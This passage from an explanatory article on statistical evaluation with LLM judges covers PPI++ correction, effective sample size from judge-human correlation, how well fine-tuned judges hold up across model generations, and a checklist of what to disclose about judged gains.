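The cheaper methods give narrow intervals that are far from the true gain of 40 points. PPI++ improves only slightly on using the human labels alone, by about as much as labelling 88 more prompts would.

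Nearly all of that improvement comes from the tuned model. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally precise without a judge:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\,(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N)}$$

N is the total number of answers, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the example, ρ² is 0.49 for the tuned model's answers, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as 331 human labels alone. For the base model's answers, ρ² is 0.07, and 200 labels are as informative as 212. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using.

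If only 200 labels are available, splitting them between the models is better than using them all on one. Fiedler tested this by labelling both models' answers to half of the calibration questions. In mathematics, the PPI++ estimates of the difference between the models were then −0.9 and −0.8 points with the two judges. The intervals included the true value but were wider than with twice as many labels.

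The baseline's human labels can be reused in later fine-tuning experiments as long as its answers and the test prompts don't change, but each new tuned model needs its own labels. Changing the judge requires no new human labels, because the new judge can mark the same calibration answers.

### Judges trained on another generation's answers

Some researchers fine-tune the judge on labelled answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well such judges work on answers from weaker or stronger models than those that produced their training data. They used difficult mathematics problems, which the weaker models solved about 25% of the time and the stronger ones about 45%. Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and a judge had to pick the right one whichever came first. They trained three judge models on each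 group's answers, using three training methods.

All nine judges trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. But the three judge models had already done 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the stronger answers before this training, so at least part of the drop is probably because the material was harder. Training on stronger answers helped in every case, most of all for Ministral-8B, which improved from 53.3% to 60.9%. Judges trained on stronger answers also did well on weaker ones, scoring between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above the judges trained on the weaker answers.

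This favours training a judge on recent, strong answers if it must mark several generations of models. It doesn't show that such a judge can handle a base model's output, because the answers all came from instruction-tuned models. The wrong ones were failed attempts to solve a problem, and may have been quite unlike a reply that turns into a forum thread.

A trained judge can also seem more accurate than it is when it grades answers to questions from its training data. Mistral-24B, trained on stronger answers with the most successful method, scored 81.3% on new answers to its training questions and 71.1% on answers to new questions. The calibration set should therefore exclude prompts from the judge's training data, or the judge's estimated error rates will be lower than its actual error rates in the test.

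### What to disclose

Official guidance is still developing. With NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency asked for comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide, and wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Fiedler and Arawjo have each published a checklist. For a judged gain, the most useful items from the two are:

- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and the data that the researcher used to train it or adjust its prompt;
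- the number of labelled answers from each model, how the researcher chose them, who marked them, and how often the markers agreed;
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and the difference in J, all with intervals;
- the raw gain, the corrected gain and the method of correction, including whether the models shared labels;
- the interval for the gain, and whether it covers the choice of prompts, the limited number of labels and repeated runs of the judge.

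If J is low or differs clearly between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result. Reporting the gain from the human labels alone also helps, since it takes no extra work and requires no assumptions about the judge. In the example with 400 labels, that gain would be about 40 points, and a corrected gain of 8 points beside it would show that the shared error rates were wrong.
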